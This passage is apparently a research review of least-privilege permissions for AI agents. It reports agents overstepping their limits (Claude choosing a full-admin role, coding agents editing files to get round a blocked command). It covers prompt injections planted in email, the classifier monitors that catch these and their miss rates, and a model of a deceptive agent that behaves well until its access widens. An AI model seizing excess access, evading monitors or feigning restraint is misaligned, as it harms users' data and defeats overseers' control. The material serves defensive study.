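With another organisation's agent, the publisher has little control over what happens inside the institute's systems, but it can hold the institute responsible. A signed record is much more useful here, especially if the contract makes the institute liable for its agent's actions whether or not anyone intended the violation. Without that term, the institute could blame the model, the developer or a planted instruction, and the publisher would have to work out which explanation was true.

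The publisher can still enforce terms on its own server, which can refuse requests for internal datasets and limit how much the agent downloads in an hour. Once the data has left the server, the publisher depends on the institute to follow the terms, so it should release only as much data as it could tolerate being misused.

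## How well do models choose their own safety mechanisms?

Models are fairly good at judging another agent's actions one at a time, and in one large test a model did this far better than people. They are less reliable when they write rules in advance, and they tend to give themselves too many permissions when they choose their own.

### Picking from a menu

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A cloud role is a named set of permissions, so this was close to Claude choosing its own permissions from a list. Auto mode's classifier, a separate model, blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

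*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each request, the model read short descriptions of 20 skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of task, and picked one. Often several skills could do the job, and the right answer was the one with the least privilege. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, mostly by picking a skill with more privilege than the task needed.

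Failure rates depended heavily on the wording of the request. They were between 3.3% and 16.7% when the wording made the necessary privilege nearly explicit, and between 75.3% and 87.3% when it suggested a broader scope than the task needed. The models did not see the privilege levels and had no instruction to prefer the lowest, so these figures describe default behaviour, not how well models can follow such a rule.

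Some models did much better in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 544 scenarios had three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. An agent failed if it used a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10% of scenarios, but six of the eleven models failed in more than 30%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed in 64.9%.

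FORTIS also tested Sonnet 4.6, which failed on 40.3% of requests. FORTIS deliberately made the broader skills more convenient, whereas Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios whose wording made the narrow tools look weak. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent will overreach in ordinary work.

The agents became less careful when their tools failed. Yang and colleagues made some calls to narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35. A coding agent that can't get a test to run faces a similar situation.

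Labeling each tool to show the agent how powerful it is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that these labels reduced premature use of powerful tools on every model where the problem was common enough to measure, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. But the labels often only delayed the switch to a powerful tool, especially after a narrow one failed.

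Training can help too. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model scored 34 percentage points higher than the untrained version on a measure of safe task completion, although both had the same instructions to use the least privilege. On unfamiliar tools, the trained model still did much better with those instructions than without them.

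An agent also chooses its own permissions, in effect, when nobody has told it the limits of its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder where one of the old files was the only copy of some production passwords. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to touch when the prompt spelled this out, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the prompt did not.

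The software around the model mattered even more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product running it. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had much lower rates than the three more permissive products.

### Writing rules before a task

A model can also write rules for a task and leave ordinary code to enforce them. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, Conseca. The developer first decides which information an outsider probably can't alter, such as file names and the user's contacts. A policy model reads only that information, the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a condition for each type of tool call, with a reason that a person can check.

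Unlike the agent, the policy model can't read incoming email, so an instruction planted in an email can't change the rules. The two run separately, although the prototype appears to have used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy model forbids deletion, and allows sending only if the sender is Alice, the recipient is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". These rules are sensible, but the sample code looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept an address at work.community, a different domain. A person reading the model's stated reason would not notice this error.

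Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with two fixed policies on 20 tasks, running each task five times. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked forwarding when it was inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | yes |
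| Written by the model for each task | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca finished about as many tasks as the loose policy. It also blocked the forwarding, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions in urgent emails. The researchers used a small number of invented tasks and call the results preliminary.

The policy model can't read email, so it struggles with a request like "do what my manager's email asks". *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gets around this by letting the rules change during the task. In its example, a user asks the agent to carry out Alice's to-do list, which is in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading messages and posting the summary. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to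 an outsider.

A program called an SMT solver, which decides questions of logic, checks every change to the rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that adds a call needs approval, so even if the planted instruction leads the model to propose the forwarding, the model can't add that permission unnoticed. This protection depends on the first set of rules, which may already be too broad, and on the judgement of whoever approves the additions.

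Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the researchers approved every addition to the rules automatically, which made the test harder for Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those too.

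These results look much weaker with smaller models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran Progent on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. Each model wrote the rules for its own actions, and attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models. The rules also interfered with legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agents completed 43.8% of tasks with Progent and 59.4% without it.

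Their alternative, CapLite, takes its rules from fixed code. Before the model reads any outside data, it has to list every action that will change something. The code then allows an action only if the user confirms it or the user's request states whom or what it affects, such as the recipient or the amount.

| Defence | Source of the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
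|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 16.66% | 50.2% |
| Progent | the agent's own model | 4.85% | 40.6% |
| CaMeL | people | 0.14% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | fixed code | 0% | 29.0% |

In CaMeL, the model writes a program for the task, and policies people wrote in advance limit where the program can send data. For one model, 68% of the programs didn't run. A mistake in such a program usually only makes the task fail, whereas a mistake in Progent's rules can let an attack through.

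CapLite's perfect score covers only attacks that need a tool call. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from changing the agent's final answer. Strict rules explain only part of its low completion rate. In 43% of its failures when there was no attack, the model's plan had left out an action the task needed.

Models also write faulty rules when nobody is attacking them. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model turned written requirements into Rego, a language for access rules. The model was not an agent writing rules for itself. It made errors in 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something. Some of these refused access by default but contained no explicit ban, so another rule could still allow the action. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended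 on who owned a record. Another typical mistake is to turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admits every nurse. All of these errors can pass a syntax check.

People also write bad rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, cites a study that rated 69% to 98% of developers' lists of banned commands as fragile. None of the enforcement papers covered in the review examined what happens when the policy is wrong.

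### Judging each action

Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a separate classifier for review.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews that action with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

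| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

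In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level.

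The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. But these problems don't easily explain such a large gap, and the result is good evidence that a person who clicks through dozens of prompts provides little protection.

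People do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

| Who decided | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The person approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
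| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 39.6% |

Yan described each action in plain language and showed at most 18 prompts, which probably helped. The excess actions were also milder than Anthropic's planted commands, and some people may have welcomed them. Of the people asked about every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport.

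In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the person, so each one that went ahead had the person's approval. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The difference between the second and third groups wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

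### How much does the classifier miss?

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Planted commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier saw | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

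For the second test, Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the 7% includes the attacks used for the improvement, it may overstate the classifier's performance. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

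The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April. The test requests had a clear purpose but left the exact target or the level of risk open. More than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it saw. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so their figures don't contradict the 17%, but real users do write vague requests.

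Reviewers like this can also miss harm that doesn't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes old build files but can delete the source code if a project's settings file has been changed. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a separate model what happened. If that model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six was auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score is weak evidence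 about the version Anthropic ships. Caper has to cut off outside network access during the trial run, because it can't undo an action once data has left.

The software developer Willison (2026), in *Simon Willison's Weblog*, raises a similar worry about auto mode. A malicious package could tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package could then steal data. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation.

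A separate test of prompt injection had better results. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the classifier may have contributed little.

### Bargaining in free text

Success in Agora is weak evidence that models can negotiate permissions well. Agora's models negotiate only a format, and a bad format mostly wastes effort, while a bad agreement about permissions could expose a company's data.

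Free text also gives one model a chance to influence the other's judgement. When Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the tests for overreach, although the agent wasn't trying to bargain. A model that argued for looser terms might do more damage, particularly if it were more capable than the other model. The supplier's agent could describe an unnecessary permission as a technical requirement, and a weaker coding agent might accept the explanation.

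Somoza's protocol avoids much of this by calculating the overlap between two lists, so the two sides have nothing to negotiate once each has written its list. If agents bargain freely instead, a runtime that enforces the deployer's limits can still reject what they agree to.

### When the guard shares the agent's mistakes

A second model adds most protection when it gets different things wrong from the agent. Let A be the event that the agent proposes a harmful action and M the event that the guard misses it. The chance that harm gets through is

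P(A and M) = P(A) × P(M | A).

Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and its guard misses 10% of harmful actions in a general test. If the guard also misses 10% of this agent's harmful actions, they get through in 0.1% of tasks. But if whatever misleads the agent also tends to mislead the guard, the guard might miss 60%, which the general test wouldn't show, and harmful actions would get through in 0.6% of tasks.

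Xu and colleagues found a pattern consistent with a model making the same mistakes when it writes rules as when it acts. Attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, and it also rose for the undefended agent. The larger models were easier to mislead, and the rules they wrote didn't make up for it. However, the larger models may simply have attempted more of the attacks while their rules stayed about equally good.

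Changing the model that writes the rules while keeping the agent the same gives a cleaner test. Shi and colleagues tried several rule-writing models with a GPT-4o agent, and attack success stayed below 5% with all of them. They also had GPT-4o write rules for other agents.

| Agent, with GPT-4o writing the rules | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
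| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% | 94% |

GPT-4o did at least as well when it wrote rules for itself as when it wrote them for the other two agents. Those agents already resisted most attacks, so the remaining attacks may have been harder to stop. Still, there is no sign here that using the same model to write the rules and run the agent was a serious weakness.

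What each model can read may matter more than whether the two models are the same. Conseca's policy model never reads incoming email, and auto mode's classifier never reads tool outputs, so a planted instruction can't reach either one directly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly recommends that Progent use an isolated second model to evaluate each change to the rules. Isolation doesn't help with a mistake that both models would make without a planted instruction, such as reading "clean up" as permission to delete.

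Even a person and a classifier can miss the same commands. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands auto mode allowed (5%), but 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the combined block rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

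### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a fixed menu of permission bundles with rules that a model writes for each task, using the same agent and the same tasks. Conseca's test comes fairly close, but its two fixed policies were extremes, and each had to serve all 20 tasks. A menu with a few options in between might have blocked the forwarding and still let the agent finish most of its work. Xu and colleagues tested fixed rules and model-written rules on the same tasks, but CapLite has no menu. Yan's participants had something like a menu, but the alternative was to have a model or a person approve each action.

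A fair experiment would include tasks the menu wasn't designed for, because model-written rules should do best on those. In the Slack example, Progent narrows the rules to allow messages only to the user's own account, whose name the agent has just looked up. A general menu couldn't name that account in advance. The experiment would also need to count permissions that the agent received but didn't need, because counting completed tasks and blocked attacks wouldn't reveal all of them.

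It could also include a third option. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, in which software helps developers draft policies while they build an application. The developers can review and correct the drafts, and the runtime then enforces the result without writing new rules during a task. This gives developers time to notice that a rule for work.com also accepts work.community. When an action fails the check, the system can ask the user or guide the agent on how to continue, so an unforeseen task may still lead to the kind of prompt that people tend to approve.

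## How much choice should a model get when its aims are uncertain?

Economists have studied a similar question about officials, managers and regulators. In their theory of delegation, a principal has the authority to decide, but an agent knows more about the decision and wants something different. The principal can't pay the agent to behave well, so it limits the options and lets the agent pick. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives the example of elected officials who know current spending needs better than the legislature but are tempted to overspend. The legislature can respond by setting a spending limit.

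A deployer that offers a coding agent a menu of permissions is in much the same position. The agent may have more information than the deployer about what the task needs, but its aims may also favor more access than the deployer wants to give it.

### The standard case

The theory goes back to Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. A survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), states the problem compactly. The principal picks a set of options D to maximise

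E[u_P(y\*(θ), θ)],

where θ is what only the agent knows, y\*(θ) is the option in D that the agent likes best given θ, and u_P is the principal's payoff.

In the simplest version, a task needs some level of access t between 0 (none) and 1 (everything), and all levels are equally likely. Only the agent learns t. If the agent takes access y, the deployer's loss is (y − t)², so too little access is as bad as too much. The agent prefers t + b, where b is its bias.

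If the deployer fixes one level for every task, the best choice is 1/2, with an average loss of 1/12. If the agent chooses freely, it always takes b too much, and the loss is b². The deployer can also set a cap c and let the agent take anything up to it. The agent then takes t + b where the cap allows and c otherwise, which gives an average loss of

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The derivative is b² − (1 − c)², so for b up to 1/2 the best cap is c = 1 − b, with a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. For larger b, the agent's choices have no value to the deployer, who should fix the level at 1/2.

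*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) had already identified this cap as the best deterministic rule. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that rules that use chance can't beat it either. For more general preferences, *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found that an unbroken range of options is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

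With a bias of b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.01 for free choice and 0.083 for one fixed level. Most of the benefit comes from letting the agent choose. The cap reduces the remaining loss by only 13%, because an agent with a small, known bias is not very dangerous.

### Asking the agent what it needs

The deployer could instead keep the decision and ask the agent how much access the task requires. But the deployer can't check the answer, and an agent that wants extra access has a reason to exaggerate. Economists call such unverifiable claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the agent's message here can reveal only which of several ranges the required access falls in.

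In the standard case, the ranges are very coarse. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, an MIT course lecture, derives the condition that the boundaries between them must meet:

tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b, starting from t₀ = 0 and ending at 1.

With b = 0.1 and two ranges, 2t₁ + 0.4 = 1, so the boundary t₁ is 0.3. Three ranges are impossible because t₁ would have to be negative. The agent can therefore say only "0.3 or less" or "more than 0.3", and the deployer responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent whose task needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Any finer message would give some agents a reason to exaggerate.

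| Arrangement when b = 0.1 | Deployer's average loss |
|---|---|
| One fixed level, 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Agent sends one message, deployer decides | 0.031 |
| Agent chooses freely | 0.010 |
| Agent chooses anything up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |

The menu does better because the deployer commits to it in advance. Without that commitment, a deployer who is asked for 0.6 will suspect that the agent really needs 0.5 and grant less, so the agent will ask for more next time. More rounds of conversation can help somewhat, but Goltsman and colleagues point out that talk can never do better than a binding rule.

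Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking for advice with handing over the decision. Handing it over is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than handing the decision over fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a reason not to require approval for routine actions, but a much weaker reason not to require it for dangerous ones, because the conflict with an AI agent might well be extreme.

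*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how much harm a hostile AI can do with claims that can't be verified. Suppose a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and asks an AI how need relates to a trait that 60% of patients have. In truth, all the patients without the trait need the treatment and none of the others do. The AI reports that two-thirds of those with the trait need it and nobody else does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits everything the doctor knows, and the doctor treats exactly the wrong patients.

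The proposed remedy is to limit how many patients the AI's answer can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI may use only a trait that picks out 1% of patients, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The doctor limits the damage from a bad AI but gives up most of the benefit of a good one.

### When a few agents take everything

A deployer who hasn't verified a model's values is more likely to think that the agent is probably fine but might be seriously misaligned than to think that it has a small, constant bias. The following calculation is an illustration made for this comparison, with assumptions chosen for simplicity.

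Suppose that with probability p the agent is greedy and always takes the most access allowed. Otherwise it is well behaved and takes exactly what the task needs, up to the cap c. A well-behaved agent causes a loss only when the task needs more than c, which averages

∫ from c to 1 of (t − c)² dt = (1 − c)³/3.

A greedy agent takes c every time, so its average loss is [c³ + (1 − c)³]/3. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives an expected loss of

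[(1 − c)³ + p c³]/3.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − c)² = p c², so the best cap is

c = 1/(1 + √p).

| Chance that the agent is greedy | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.00031 | 0.00033 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.057 | 0.17 |

The square root makes the cap respond strongly to small risks. Lowering the cap from 1 by a small amount ε increases the loss with a well-behaved agent by only about ε³/3, because few tasks need the withheld access and those tasks fall only slightly short. The same change reduces the expected loss from a greedy agent by about pε. Some cap is therefore worth having whenever p is above zero, and a 1% risk justifies withholding the top 9% of the scale.

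When a deployer doesn't know an agent's bias, offering two menus and seeing which one the agent picks may not help. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, found that the principal should offer every agent the same cap if the loss is squared or punishes large errors even more heavily. The greedy agent above is an extreme case of Tanner's model. Its bias is so large that it always wants the maximum, so it would pick whichever menu went higher.

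### If nobody enforces the cap

Now suppose the cap is only a written rule. A well-behaved agent still respects it, but a greedy one ignores it and takes everything, for an average loss of 1/3. The expected loss becomes

[(1 − p)(1 − c)³ + p]/3.

If the cap c is not enforced, the loss falls steadily as c rises, so it is best to have no cap. An unenforced cap restrains only the agents that don't need one. With p = 0.01, an unenforced cap of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.0036, slightly worse than the 0.0033 with no cap. If the runtime enforces the same cap, the loss drops to 0.0028.

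That conclusion assumes the well-behaved agent knows exactly what the deployer wants. Real models often guess wrong, and an explicit rule can then help a lot, as it did in the hacking tests described earlier. An agent that wants t + b but obeys written limits fits that case better. When such agents are mixed with greedy ones that ignore the rule, the best unenforced cap is 1 − b, whatever the value of p. A written limit can therefore correct honest overreach, but making it stricter out of fear of a misaligned agent only hinders the honest one.

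Partial enforcement has a similar, odd effect. If p = 0.1 and the runtime stops a greedy agent only half the time, the best cap rises from 0.76 to 0.81, because a strict cap now prevents less harm but hinders the well-behaved agent just as much. The deployer would usually do better to repair the enforcement than to loosen the cap.

The cap also has to come from the deployer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on an old distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that proposes the menu can gain real authority even if managers still approve the result. In the calculation above, a greedy agent that drafted its own menu would propose a cap of 1 and probably give a plausible reason for it.

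### How much depends on the assumptions?

The best cap depends heavily on how the loss grows with the error. If the loss grows with the m-th power of the error, the same steps give a best cap of c = 1/(1 + p^(1/m)). At p = 0.01, this is 0.99 for a loss proportional to the error (m = 1), 0.91 for m = 2, and 0.76 for m = 4. Tanner's result about offering one menu also fails when the loss is proportional to the error. With two equally likely biases of 0.1 and 0.4, the principal gains slightly by offering a choice between a moderate range and a set with a gap in the middle. The less biased agent picks the set with the gap because it values the low options there.

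Squared loss also treats a greedy agent's excess access as no worse than an honest agent's shortage, whereas a leaked database is usually much worse than an unfinished task. Suppose the deployer counts every loss from a greedy agent 100 times. At p = 0.01 the expected loss is

[1.99(1 − c)³ + c³]/3,

and the best cap falls from 0.91 to about 0.59. This is almost the same cap as if half of all agents were greedy. It is expensive, since a well-behaved agent would now lack the access it needs on 41% of tasks.

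Even that may be too generous. This weighting also counts the shortfall 100 times when a greedy agent has too little access for the task, so the cap can never fall below 0.5, however large the weight. If the deployer applies the weight only to excess access, the best cap is 1/(1 + √(100p)), or 0.5 at p = 0.01. At the same p, a weight of 10,000 lowers the cap to 0.09. This second version seems more sensible for irreversible harm.

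Nobody knows p, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) criticises the classic models for assuming, unrealistically for AI, that the principal knows the agent's bias. For a single decision in this illustration, the uncertainty is manageable because the expected loss depends only on the average of the deployer's estimates. A deployer who thinks that 0.1% and 10% are equally likely should use about 5%, which gives a cap of 0.82. The direction of an error matters, though, because assuming 1% when the truth is 10% adds 0.0061 to the loss, nearly twice as much as assuming 10% when the truth is 1%.

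The deployer may not know how much access tasks usually need either. Jia finds that if the deployer knows only the average, drawing the cap at random and telling the agent the result gives the best worst-case guarantee, because any fixed cap does badly for some pattern of tasks. The solution in *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also uses random menus, some of which have a default option with a gap above it. An administrator would probably find a random permission limit hard to defend, and randomizing helps most when the mix of tasks is unusually unlucky.

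Gaps can be useful even without randomness. In an example of Jia's, restated on the scale used here, tasks need either 0.4 or 0.9, and the agent wants 0.1 more. A menu with only those two options gives the deployer a perfect result, since an agent that wants 0.5 finds 0.4 much closer than 0.9. The best cap allows 0.5 and has a loss of 0.005. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that this works for any number of equally spaced and equally likely needs, provided the bias is no more than half the distance between them. This supports offering a few distinct permission bundles instead of a sliding scale, as long as tasks fall into a few types. Bundles don't help against a greedy agent, which will take the top one.

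Access varies along more than one scale, as the earlier comparison of reading every document with editing one project showed. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that a principal can set separate limits on separate decisions if the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision and the preferences in each have a similar structure. Permissions often fail to meet the first condition because some are dangerous only in combination, and separate limits would miss most of that danger.

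The range of decisions delegated to an agent also matters. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every possible decision only to an agent with nearly identical values, but a less aligned agent can still be worth using for a particular kind of problem. They also note that a more capable agent can face problems a person never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Wider access could therefore change which tasks arise, but the formula for the best cap assumes the tasks are fixed.

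### Can an agent earn a wider menu?

These calculations concern a single decision, but deployers use the same agent repeatedly and could widen its menu after good behaviour. In the simplest case this works almost immediately, because a greedy agent that always takes the maximum permissions can be identified on the first task that needs fewer.

An agent that expects a reward for restraint could take only what each task needs until the deployer raises the cap. Let a be the chance that a greedy agent behaves well on any one task. After n tasks without overreach, counting only tasks that needed less than the cap, the deployer's estimate of p should be

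pₙ = p aⁿ/(1 − p + p aⁿ).

Starting from p = 0.1, the best caps for the next task, treated as a single decision, are as follows.

| Chance that a greedy agent behaves well on each task | At the start | After 10 good tasks | After 50 good tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A long record of good behaviour is good evidence that an agent isn't careless or impulsive, but almost no evidence that it isn't patiently waiting to overreach. Strict penalties make the record less informative, because a greedy agent that would lose all future access after a single overreach has a strong reason to wait. The deployer still benefits from the good behaviour while it lasts, but the risk is then greatest just after the deployer widens the menu. A greedy agent causes an average loss of 0.15 per task at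 a cap of 0.76, and 0.33 with no cap.

Secret tests are one way around this. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which the principal gives an AI tasks without saying which are real. If the AI has imperfect memory and the principal can run enough tests, the principal does as well as if it had known the AI's aims from the start. Some misaligned AIs eventually reveal themselves, and the others behave well to avoid detection. A deployer could sometimes offer the agent a wide menu of permissions in a sandbox where the access isn't real. But the agent must be unable to tell the sandbox from real deployment, and current models are fairly good at recognising tests. Starting each session without notes from earlier ones would help meet the imperfect-memory condition.

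Fresh sessions also change who has a reputation to protect. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) models one lasting principal who deals with a series of agents, each of whom stays for a single period and so can't gain anything by waiting. When biases are small, a simple cap is still the best arrangement for almost any pattern of needs. A deployer who starts a new session for every task is in a similar position, unless the model cares about what later copies of itself will be allowed to do.

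Copies of the same model may also all be greedy together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and puts the chance of greed at 1%. If the agents were independent, about ten would be greedy. If they all run the same model and greed is a property of the model, there is a 99% chance that none are greedy and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected loss is the same, but a company that could cope with ten incidents might not survive a thousand at once. It should therefore set a lower cap than the formula suggests and widen the menu for a few copies first.

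A good record also applies only to the model and prompt that produced it. When the vendor replaces the model, the deployer should go back to the starting cap, even if the new version has the same name.
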